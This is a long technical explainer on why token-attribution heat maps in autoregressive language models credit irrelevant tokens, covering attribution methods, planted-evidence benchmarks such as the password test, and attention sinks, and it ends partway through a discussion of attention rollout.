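# Spurious attribution to earlier tokens in autoregressive language models, and how to filter it out

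## Token attribution and what makes it spurious

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Token attribution estimates how much each earlier token contributed to a token the model has written. Each earlier token gets an attribution score, and software usually shows the scores as a heat map over the text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) mentions uses such as helping a developer check whether an invented fact in a summary came from the source document, and helping a safety researcher find which part of a prompt set off a harmful answer.

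These maps often assign substantial scores to tokens that plainly don't matter, such as the first token of the prompt, a comma, or the words of an unrelated sentence. Attribution is spurious when a token gets a substantial score but is irrelevant to the question someone is asking about the prediction. The score may be wrong, it may be correct for a different question, or the model may really depend on the irrelevant word. Telling these cases apart requires a rough understanding of what the model computes and how the scores are produced.

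### How the model predicts a token

Call the prompt $x$ and the tokens that the model generates $y_1, y_2, \dots$ At step $t$ the model computes

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next piece of the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens over all steps gives the probability of the whole output. The token whose prediction needs explaining is the *target token*. Everything before it is the *context*: the prompt plus the *generated prefix*, meaning the tokens that the model itself has already written.

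The usual architecture is the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. Only a few of its parts matter for attribution. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one position at one layer is a *hidden state*. Inside each layer, several attention heads run in parallel, and each head moves information to position $i$ only from that position and earlier ones. The head computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j \le i$, and these weights are positive and sum to one. It also computes a value vector $v_j$ from each hidden state and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. The contribution of position $j$ therefore depends on both the weight and the value vector. A large weight on a tiny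 vector transfers almost nothing. This is roughly what happens at an *attention sink*, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention but contributes little content.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. This *residual connection* lets information about the original token survive into the upper layers. The output layer then turns the last position's hidden state into a raw score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit leaves them unchanged.

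### How the methods assign scores

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define tokens as influencing an output if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. Let $f(c)$ be the target token's logit or probability given the context $c$. *Ablation* removes, masks or replaces token $i$ and takes the drop $f(c) - f(c_{-i})$ as its score. This takes one run of the model per token, but it can miss combined effects because it tests each token alone. Testing every combination is infeasible. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, put the number of runs at $2^n$ for $n$ components of a network, and the same formula gives more than a billion runs for a context of thirty tokens. Ablated text may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction can change because the input is odd, regardless of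 what the missing token meant.

A *surrogate model* needs fewer runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random subsets of the context's sentences, records how probable the model's original response remains after each deletion, and fits a linear function whose weights are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a handful of sentences usually accounts for a given statement, and in one example 32 such ablations sufficed for a context of 98 sentences. The 2025 follow-up, AT2, uses ablations to learn, once per model, how much to rely on each attention head. It can then score a new text from the attention weights alone.

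Gradient methods estimate a token's effect without removing it. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} f$ measures how fast $f$ changes as the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$ shifts slightly, and a single backward pass computes it for all tokens. *Gradient times input* scores token $i$ as $\nabla_{e_i} f \cdot e_i$. This score can miss a token's effect if $f$ has already levelled off at the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $g(u) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at $u=0$ to 1 at $u=1$ and then stays flat. At $u=2$ the slope is zero, so $u$ gets a score of zero, even though it is the only input and raised the function from 0 to 1.

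Their remedy is *Integrated Gradients*, which accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $e'$ to the actual input $e$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ runs over the coordinates of the input, and a token's score is the sum over its own coordinates. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the function. For reasonably smooth functions, the scores add up to $f(e) - f(e')$, a property called *completeness*. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. It corresponds to no word, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

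In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points and use completeness to check the sum. Nguyen found large errors in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The median gap between the scores' actual total and the total required by completeness was 121 percent at 50 steps and still 47 percent at 200, largely because the router kept changing its selection along the path. The scores could still identify useful tokens, since deleting tokens from the highest score downward beat random orderings for 91 percent of the target tokens. Conversely, scores can satisfy completeness and still be uninformative. Arora and colleagues discuss a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, according to which methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at how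 a model responds to local changes in its input.

*Relevance propagation* starts from the target's logit and distributes it backward, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions in the forward pass. The total stays constant, so the token scores sum to the logit, apart from the network's bias terms. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) points out that the standard version treats attention weights as constants, so a token gets no credit for affecting where the attention went. A newer variant, AttnLRP, splits the credit between the weights and the value vectors. Plain gradients don't need this simplification, but they measure how the logit would change if the input changed slightly, not what each token contributed to the logit itself.

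Attention weights provide the scores that need the least extra computation, since the model has already computed them. Averaging them over heads and layers works tolerably for some models and very poorly for others. One problem is that a hidden state in the upper layers already mixes many tokens, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the original token there. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced *attention rollout*, which tries to trace this mixing. It averages the heads of each layer into a matrix $W$, accounts for the residual connection by setting $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$ (with $I$ the identity matrix), and multiplies the $A$'s of successive layers together. In the paper's test on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with ablation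 scores, while rollout reached 0.71.

That model could attend in both directions, however, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour the start of the text in a text generator, where a position cannot attend to later tokens. For example, with three tokens and two layers in which every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and its predecessors, rollout attributes 32 percent of the third position's content to the first token and 24 percent to the second, though the third position attended to both equally. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

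These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices built into each method, such as the baseline or how it defines a word's absence, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. So a disagreement between two heat maps doesn't by itself prove that either is wrong.

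### Why a text generator is not just a classifier

Many of these attribution methods come from work on classifiers, which take one input and return one label. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) observes that each generation step of a language model is also a classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels, so any classifier method can explain any single step.

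Attribution becomes more complicated when a model generates many tokens. Each step has a new target, so an answer of 200 tokens has 200 heat maps, and someone has to choose which to look at or how to combine them. The context also grows, so the last token has 199 more earlier tokens to which it could be attributed than the first. Generated tokens also become inputs to later steps. Suppose a prompt mentions 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12". The final "12" may depend mostly on the "12" in the working, which in turn depends on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz criticise a common shortcut that discards all scores on generated tokens and adds up the rest, because it leaves out this indirect dependence on the prompt.

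### Three kinds of spurious attribution

*Method error* occurs when the score misrepresents what the model computed. For example, a model might continue "The museum opens at nine and closes at" with "five", while an attention-based score gives 60 percent of the credit to the opening "The". The attention weight on "The" was high, but its value vectors were close to zero, and replacing "The" with "Our" does not change the probability of "five". Nothing is wrong with the model, so the remedy is a better method, such as one that accounts for the value vectors, and a check of its scores against the effects of actual changes to the input.

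In *question mismatch*, a score is correct for one question but someone reads it as the answer to another. Suppose a model summarises a company report and writes "Revenue fell by 12 percent". The score for "percent" lands almost entirely on "12", which the model had just written, and this is correct because "12" is what made "percent" likely. An auditor who wants to know which sentence of the report lies behind the claim might conclude that the report played no part, but the scores don't support that conclusion. A more accurate method would not help, because it would still give "12" most of the credit. The auditor needs a different computation, with the question settled beforehand, including which tokens may receive credit.

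In *irrelevant dependence*, the prediction really does change with a word that has no bearing on the task. Suppose we ask a model, "Ann has 12 apples and gives away 4. Her brother is 5 years old. How many apples does she have left?" It answers 3, but answers 8 if we remove the sentence about her brother. A high score on "5" is then accurate, and the fault is in the model. Filtering the "5" out of the heat map would hide the problem without correcting the answer. Correcting it requires training the model differently or removing the sentence before the model reads it. Sundararajan and colleagues found a real case when they applied Integrated Gradients to a small model that classified questions by type. The model used the name "charles" as a sign that a question called for a yes or no answer.

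The kinds are easy to tell apart in these examples because the answer is given, but with a real model it can be hard. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between artifacts of altering the input, faults in the model, and faults in the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms such as completeness, but given Nguyen's measurements and the theorem on guessing, axioms don't settle the matter either.

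### Faithfulness and plausibility

The literature judges heat maps by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility, which differ on what counts as spurious attribution. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *faithful* to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its decision, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people. For attribution scores, faithfulness is how well they match what affects the model's output, and plausibility is how well they match what a person would mark as relevant. The score on the brother's age is faithful but implausible. A map that highlighted "12" and "4" instead would be much more plausible, but it would hide the reason for the mistake.

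Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by how it looks, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would never show how the model decided. The same reasoning counts against scoring attribution methods by how well they match words marked by people. A method that never gave credit to commas would score higher whether or not the model had used them.

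Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the input. One test erases the highest-scoring tokens, which should change the prediction, and another keeps only those tokens, which should leave it the same. ContextCite makes a related distinction between *contributive* attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, and *corroborative* attribution, which looks for text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a contributive method should find the misread sentence, while a corroborative one may correctly find nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

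## How much credit goes to irrelevant text: tests with a planted answer

Erasing the highest-scoring tokens shows whether they mattered to the prediction, but not how much credit a method gave to irrelevant tokens. Measuring that requires a prompt in which the researcher already knows which tokens are relevant. The simplest way to make one is to insert a sentence containing the answer into unrelated text.

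### The password test

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the needle-in-a-haystack task, which normally tests whether a model can find a fact in a long text. Their prompts start with a system prompt, which gives general instructions such as keeping answers short, followed by a long stretch of unrelated prose. In the printed example, this is an essay about taking earplugs to a Maine island. They plant the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in the prose and end the prompt by asking for the password. After checking that the model answers correctly, they use each attribution method to score how much every token of the prompt contributed to "Yin".

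Zhang and colleagues count the system prompt, the planted sentence and the question as relevant, and the unrelated prose, or *distractor text*, as irrelevant. Their measure is the *Hit Ratio*:

$$\text{Hit Ratio} = \frac{\text{score on system prompt} + \text{score on planted sentence} + \text{score on question}}{\text{total score}}$$

A Hit Ratio of 1 means that no credit went to the distractor text. The tests lengthen this text while keeping everything else the same, and average the results over planting positions from 10 to 90 percent of the way through. A uniform baseline gives every token the same score, so its Hit Ratio is the relevant parts' share of the tokens.

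Besides AT2 and gradient times input, the main results cover four other methods. The gradient norm scores a token by the size of its gradient. TokenSHAP averages the effect of adding a token to random subsets of the others. AtMan perturbs the attention to a token and measures the effect. TDD projects hidden states onto the vocabulary to see how each token shifts the prediction. The table gives Hit Ratios in percent for the shortest and longest prompts on two models.

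| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1K tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4K | Mistral-7B, 1K | Mistral-7B, 10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |

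AT2 did best in every column, but it still gave about four fifths of its score to the distractor text at 1,000 tokens and 94 percent at 10,000. Results were similar on a third model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where AT2's ratio fell from 21.76 to 4.99 percent. With answers of several tokens, most ratios were lower still, and AT2's ratio on Mistral fell from 13.39 to 3.19 percent. The overall pattern is far too large to be noise, but the figures are averages of three runs without error bars, so I wouldn't read much into small gaps between methods.

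Zhang and colleagues show where the misplaced score lands with a heat map of AT2's scores on a 1,000-token prompt. Much of it falls on common function words such as "the", "is" and "of", on punctuation, and on sentence and paragraph breaks. They conclude that existing methods confuse tokens that dominate the attention pattern with tokens that affect the output. This is plausible for AT2, which computes its scores from attention weights, but one heat map is weak evidence about gradient methods. Function words and punctuation also make up a large part of any English text, so even uniform scores would put much of the total there. Comparing the average score per function word with the average per content word would have shown whether function words receive disproportionate credit.

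### Thousands of small scores

The fall in the Hit Ratio looks like a collapse, but some of it is arithmetic. The uniform baseline of 0.72 percent on a 10,000-token Mistral prompt implies that 72 tokens are relevant. Suppose a method gives each of them a score of 10 and each of the 9,928 distractor tokens a score of 1. The relevant tokens total 720, the distractors total 9,928, and the Hit Ratio is

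$$\frac{720}{720 + 9{,}928} \approx 6.8\%.$$

This is close to what AT2 achieved. Yet in the example every relevant token scores higher than every distractor token, so anyone looking at the heat map would find the password at once. If we cut the distractor text to 928 tokens and keep the individual scores unchanged, the Hit Ratio rises to 43.7 percent. To reach 90 percent on the long prompt, the average relevant token would have to score about 1,240 times as much as the average distractor token.

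Dividing each result by its uniform baseline removes most of the effect of length. The quotient is the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of all tokens. For AT2 on Mistral, it rises from 2.8 at 1,000 tokens to 6.0 at 3,000, 7.0 at 5,000 and 7.8 at 10,000. A little of this rise is again arithmetic, because relevant tokens make up more of the overall average in a short prompt. Comparing relevant tokens with distractor tokens alone avoids this, and the quotient still grows from 3.3 to 8.2. So AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better on average as the text got longer, even though its Hit Ratio fell by almost three quarters.

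The other results are weaker. On Mistral, the gradient norm stays between 1.3 and 1.7 times uniform at every length, so it barely separates the two groups even in short prompts. On LLaMA-2, AT2 rises from 2.8 times uniform to 4.9 at 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, then drops to 3.5 at 4,000. AtMan drops from 5.1 to 2.3 between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. These methods may fail on long prompts, or the drops may occur because 4,000 tokens nearly fill LLaMA-2's context window. Gradient times input ends at 0.9 times uniform, which is worse than spreading credit evenly without using the model.

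The Hit Ratio also depends on how concentrated the scores are. Squaring every score in the example above raises the ratio from 6.8 to 42 percent without changing the ranking. Methods that produce sparse scores therefore have an advantage. One of them is Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization, which includes a penalty that favours sparse scores and reached 15.43 percent on the 10,000-token Mistral prompts.

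Another weakness is the choice of tokens that count as relevant. The baseline for LLaMA-2 implies there are about 75. In the printed example, the planted sentence has 17 tokens and the question has 19, which leaves roughly half for the system prompt. A method could get a perfect Hit Ratio by putting all its credit on the system prompt and none on the password. Credit on an attention sink at the start of the prompt would also count as a hit if the sink is part of the system prompt. Reporting the planted sentence's share separately would have avoided this problem.

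The Hit Ratio is still useful, depending on how the scores are used. Someone who adds up the scores of whole passages, to see whether an answer came from the essay or the password sentence, would get the wrong answer from AT2 at 10,000 tokens. The same dilution occurs when tracing model outputs to training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the key evidence in a document sits in a few tokens, and that standard methods obscure it by averaging over the whole text. But someone who looks only at the highest-scoring tokens needs a good ranking, which the Hit Ratio doesn't measure. Heat maps often show only those tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), for instance, marks only the tokens in the top 10 percent of each method's scores.

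### Ranking the planted evidence

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) had already defined both kinds of measure for models that answer questions about images. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the total score that falls on the relevant object, which is the same formula as the Hit Ratio. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object. The example with scores of 10 and 1 gets 6.8 percent on the mass measure and 100 percent on the rank measure.

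Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends on rank, but on a different task, a question-answering benchmark. They deleted tokens from the lowest score upward and recorded how often the model still answered correctly. On Qwen3-14B, with 90 percent of the tokens deleted, accuracy was 56.0 percent under AT2's ranking, 41.0 percent under the gradient norm's, and 3.6 percent under the uniform baseline, which doesn't rank tokens. So the gradient norm orders tokens far better than chance, even though it hardly beats the uniform baseline on the Hit Ratio. The comparison with the password test is loose because the models and prompts differ, but it fits the arithmetic.

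For planted evidence, the usual rank-based measure is recall. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, call it the *Recovery Rate*:

$$\text{Recovery Rate} = \frac{|S_{\text{top}} \cap S_{\text{gt}}|}{|S_{\text{gt}}|}$$

Here $S_{\text{gt}}$ is the set of tokens in the planted sentences and $S_{\text{top}}$ is the tenth of the input tokens with the highest scores. A random ranking recovers 10 percent on average. Their planted sentences assign "magic numbers" to keywords, the distractor text again consists of essays, and the model, Qwen3-8B, must report the numbers for two, four or eight keywords. They use 100 correctly answered prompts of 1,024 tokens for each version. These are the recovery rates in percent for four of the methods they tested:

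| Method | 2 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one sentence at a time | 39.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| AttnLRP | 21.5 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| Information Flow Routes | 47.1 | 32.8 | 1.2 |
| FlashTrace | 48.3 | 41.3 | 7.5 |

Information Flow Routes traces how much each token's vectors contribute from layer to layer, and FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, extends it to answers of many tokens. In the test with two numbers, most of these methods do much better than chance. But even the best one ranks half of the planted tokens outside the top tenth of tokens in a fairly short prompt. Thousands of tiny scores can't explain this, because recall depends only on how the tokens rank. So misplaced credit is a real problem, not just an artifact of Zhang and colleagues' measure.

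In the column for eight numbers, every method scores below the 10 percent that a random ranking would achieve, so the methods must be systematically ranking other tokens above the evidence. The question may be responsible, since it names all eight keywords and could fill many of the 102 places if its tokens compete for them. Masking whole sentences makes this worse, because every token in a sentence gets the same score and one long, high-scoring sentence can take many of the places. There may also be too few places. If each planted sentence had 20 tokens, even a perfect ranking would recover only 64 percent of the 160 evidence tokens.

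Recall can also be too strict. To get full recall, a method must give high scores to every token of a planted sentence, including words like "the" and "is" that may do little to help the model find the number. A method that highlighted only the keyword and the number could be faithful and still get 50 percent. The Hit Ratio avoids this problem because credit anywhere in the planted sentence counts equally.

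Pan and colleagues' results also don't show whether rankings get worse in longer texts, because all the prompts in the table have the same length. A top-tenth budget would make different lengths hard to compare anyway, since it grows from about 100 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt to 1,000 in a 10,000-token prompt. A better measure is *precision at k*, the fraction of the $k$ planted tokens that appear among the top $k$. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used it for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, along with *mean rank*, the average depth to which one must read down the ranking to find all the planted tokens. Running AT2 on Zhang and colleagues' prompts with either measure would show directly whether its ranking stays accurate at 10,000 tokens.

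### Does the distractor text really have no effect?

All of these measures treat credit on distractor text as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that the distractors have zero causal influence on the output. They check that the model gives the right password, but a correct answer doesn't establish zero influence. If the probability of "Yin" were 0.95 with one essay around it and 0.70 with another, the model would answer correctly both times even though the choice of essay changed the probability.

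There are reasons to expect the essay to have some effect on the prediction. Attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the essay leaves less for the password sentence. When Zhang and colleagues planted three contradictory passwords in one prompt, the models consistently chose the first, so the prediction depends on a sentence's position as well as its content. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may answer correctly when given a short prompt but wrongly when given a long one containing the same key fact.

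TokenSHAP's results in the password test are also hard to reconcile with the distractor text having zero influence. Its averages estimate Shapley values, which are exactly zero for tokens that never change the output. On LLaMA-2 at 1,000 tokens, TokenSHAP gave 82 percent of its score to the distractor text. The cause might be sampling error, because TokenSHAP tries only some of the subsets, or the strangeness of text with random words missing. But the distractor tokens may also have real effects, particularly in subsets that lack the password, where the model has to guess from the remaining text. In that case, part of the distractor's score correctly measures those effects, and Zhang and colleagues have counted a question mismatch or an irrelevant dependence as a method error.

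The Hit Ratio can't show how large this part is. A direct test would keep the password sentence, swap the surrounding essay for others of the same length, and record how much the probability of "Yin" changes. Deleting individual distractor sentences would then show whether those with high scores are the ones that affect that probability. Without these measurements, I can only guess that the effects are small for most distractor tokens and that most of the misplaced credit is error.

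Bastings and colleagues checked more carefully that their classifiers relied on the planted text. They inserted artificial tokens into film reviews and online comments, let those tokens alone determine the correct label, and trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples. These classifiers labeled at least 99.7 percent of altered test examples correctly, while classifiers of the same design trained only on ordinary text got 50 percent, which is chance. The rest of the text was therefore no use for predicting the label, so a classifier with near-perfect accuracy must have relied on the planted tokens. This is much stronger evidence than a correct answer, though it doesn't prove that the other words had no effect on the classifier's confidence. Some popular configurations of the attribution methods still misplaced credit, even when the planted patterns were simple.

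### Other tasks and newer models

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly covers retrieval of an answer that appears word for word in a single sentence. Copying a password in this way is about the simplest thing a language model does with its context. In a summary or a chain of reasoning, several parts of the text may contribute to a word that none of them contains, so there is no planted sentence to mark as correct.

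Some tests are a little closer to ordinary use. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) joins passages from two question-answering datasets, only one of which contains the evidence. Its score rises with credit given to the evidence and falls with credit given to the other passage. However, the evidence always comes second, so a method that favours recent tokens would do well. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the position of the password. *TracLLM* (2025) plants malicious passages that induce Llama 3.1-8B to produce an attacker's chosen output. It then measures how many of the $K$ highest-scoring passages are malicious and how many of the malicious ones a method finds. The planted text demonstrably affects the output, and scoring whole passages avoids the dispute over "the" and "is", but this test doesn't measure credit given to single tokens.

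The password test used models from 2023 to early 2025. In the most recent work on planted evidence, *DELTATRACE*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran Pan and colleagues' tasks on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with a recurrent memory. FlashTrace recovered 52.9 percent of the evidence with two numbers, 38.6 percent with four and 10.7 percent with eight, and their own method recovered more each time. These figures differ only slightly from those for Qwen3-8B, so a newer model of about the same size doesn't seem to solve the problem. It is unknown whether the problem is better or worse in the much larger models that most people use. Most of these methods need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest models don't provide.

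An invented password also ensures that the answer comes from the context, because no model can know the password to Hagazin without reading the prompt. Real documents often contain facts the model already knows. When a prompt says that Paris is the capital of France, the model may produce "Paris" from that sentence, from its training, or from both. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods on text that overlapped with what the model had learned in training. The scores became unreliable and could not separate the contribution of the context from that of the model's prior knowledge.

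## Attention that carries no information

AT2's reliance on attention weights may partly explain why it credited punctuation and function words in the password test. In many heads, the first token or a full stop gets most of the weight but contributes almost nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines an attention sink by this mismatch. It cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads.

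### Why the weight has to go somewhere

To set its weights, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position and a key vector $k_j$ for each position it can see. The match between them is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each vector, and the softmax function turns matches into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

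As with logits, only the differences between matches count. If a head that copies names had equally low matches with every token because no name was needed, it would still add a blend of the entire context to the hidden state.

A sink avoids this by taking most of the weight unless another token matches strongly. Suppose the first token has a match of 8 at every position and a value vector close to zero, while 1,000 other tokens have a match of 0. The first token then gets 75 percent of the weight, and the head adds very little to the hidden state. If one of the other tokens is instead a name with a match of 12, the name gets 98 percent and the first token's share drops below 2 percent.

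Two experiments support this explanation by giving heads another way to output nothing. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. No sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) kept softmax but added a gate that can shrink a head's output depending on the current hidden state. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads that give the first token a large part of their attention. The ratio was 46.0 percent in the ordinary model and 6.4 percent with one gate per head, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 10.1. With one gate per head that ignored the hidden state,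 the ratio stayed above 41 percent, so the reduction comes from being able to switch a head off depending on the text.

The first token is a convenient default target for attention because every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never updates it with information from the rest of the text. It serves as a default almost regardless of its meaning. Gu and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if its average attention weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads qualified on natural text and 91 percent on random tokens. When they repeated one token throughout the text, the figure fell to zero because all positions then had the same hidden state.

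*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) suggests why training would favour such a default. Attention averages information across positions, and after many layers the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart, which the paper calls over-mixing. Attention to a sink with a small value vector leaves the hidden state almost unchanged, which slows the mixing. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word spread further through the other positions when the first token was removed.

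One of Sun and colleagues' results fits the over-mixing account less well. Over-mixing should be worst in long texts, where there is more to average, so training on long contexts should encourage sinks. But when they computed the training loss only on predictions after position 1,024, the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 13.0 percent, with no change in perplexity. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words by ignoring distant ones. In both accounts, a sink limits how much a head takes in, and for attribution this matters more than when the limit is useful.

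### How a token becomes a sink

A match depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle between them. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. For example, a key of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to the query matches more strongly than a key of length 3 with a cosine of 0.1. Gu and colleagues therefore compare the first key to a bias, a fixed amount added to one position's match whatever the query is. The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so the large attention weight on that token adds little content.

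This special key usually originates in *massive activations*, a few coordinates of a hidden state that are far larger than the rest. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they emerge abruptly within one layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama-2-7B. The first position attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later positions get averages of several. Averaging reduces variance (the mean of ten independent vectors has a tenth of the variance of one), so the first position stands out after the first layers of attention. A few unusually strong neurons in an early feed-forward network respond to this difference and write huge values into a few coordinates of the first position's hidden state.

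Li and colleagues tested the explanation by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, which turned it into a sink. It also became a sink when they exaggerated how far its attention output differed from the average output, but not when they only made the output vector longer. This is good evidence that escaping the averaging causes the sink in this model, since the same ordinary token becomes a sink or not depending on the intervention.

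Normalization then rescales each hidden state before attention. When a few coordinates are much larger than the others, little besides those coordinates remains after rescaling. Tokens with massive activations therefore have almost identical normalized states, and so almost identical keys, regardless of the original words. Sun and colleagues put vocabulary items in the first position of seven models, and at least 98 percent of the items developed massive activations there.

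Full stops and newlines reach the same state in a different way. Sun and colleagues found that normalization makes these tokens' vectors unusually large in the early layers, so several heads attend from the token to itself. A token that mostly attends to itself is in nearly the same situation as the first token, and the same feed-forward network amplifies it. This may explain why AT2's scores were concentrated at sentence breaks in the password test, although nobody has measured how many of those tokens were sinks.

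Massive activations are not essential to a sink, however. In Sun and colleagues' models, adding a second normalization step at the output of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but reduced the sink ratio only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. So the chain that Li and colleagues describe is only one of the ways that training can produce a sink.

GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and its queries include a learned constant. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that the first feed-forward network amplifies the vector for position 1 until its key lines up with that constant. The first position received an average attention weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11. Replacing its position vector with that of position 2 reduced this to 0.017, while erasing the token's own embedding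 left it at 0.561. Yet sinks also appear in models without the constant in the queries, without the position vectors, or even without feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces sinks in every model. A correction built around one model's circuit, such as ignoring particular coordinates, may therefore fail on another model. Comparing a token's attention weight with what the token contributes works without knowing the circuit.

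### From attention weights to spurious credit

Consider a head that attends to three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Share of credit by weight | Share by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" (sink) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 70% | 12% |
| "nine" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 20% | 70% |
| "museum" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 10% | 18% |

Using the weights as attribution scores gives "The" 70 percent of the credit. But "nine" adds a vector of length 0.40 to the head's output, while "The" adds one of length 0.07, less than a fifth as long. The error is in the attribution method. The head does use these weights, but they don't measure how much each token adds to its output. Averaging over many heads doesn't help if most of them have the same sink.

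Attention rollout compounds the error from layer to layer. Because the first position can attend only to itself, any credit that reaches it stays there. If every later position gives the first token a weight $w$ in every layer, of which rollout counts half, then after $L$ layers the share of credit left for all the other tokens is

$$(1 - 0.5w)^L.$$

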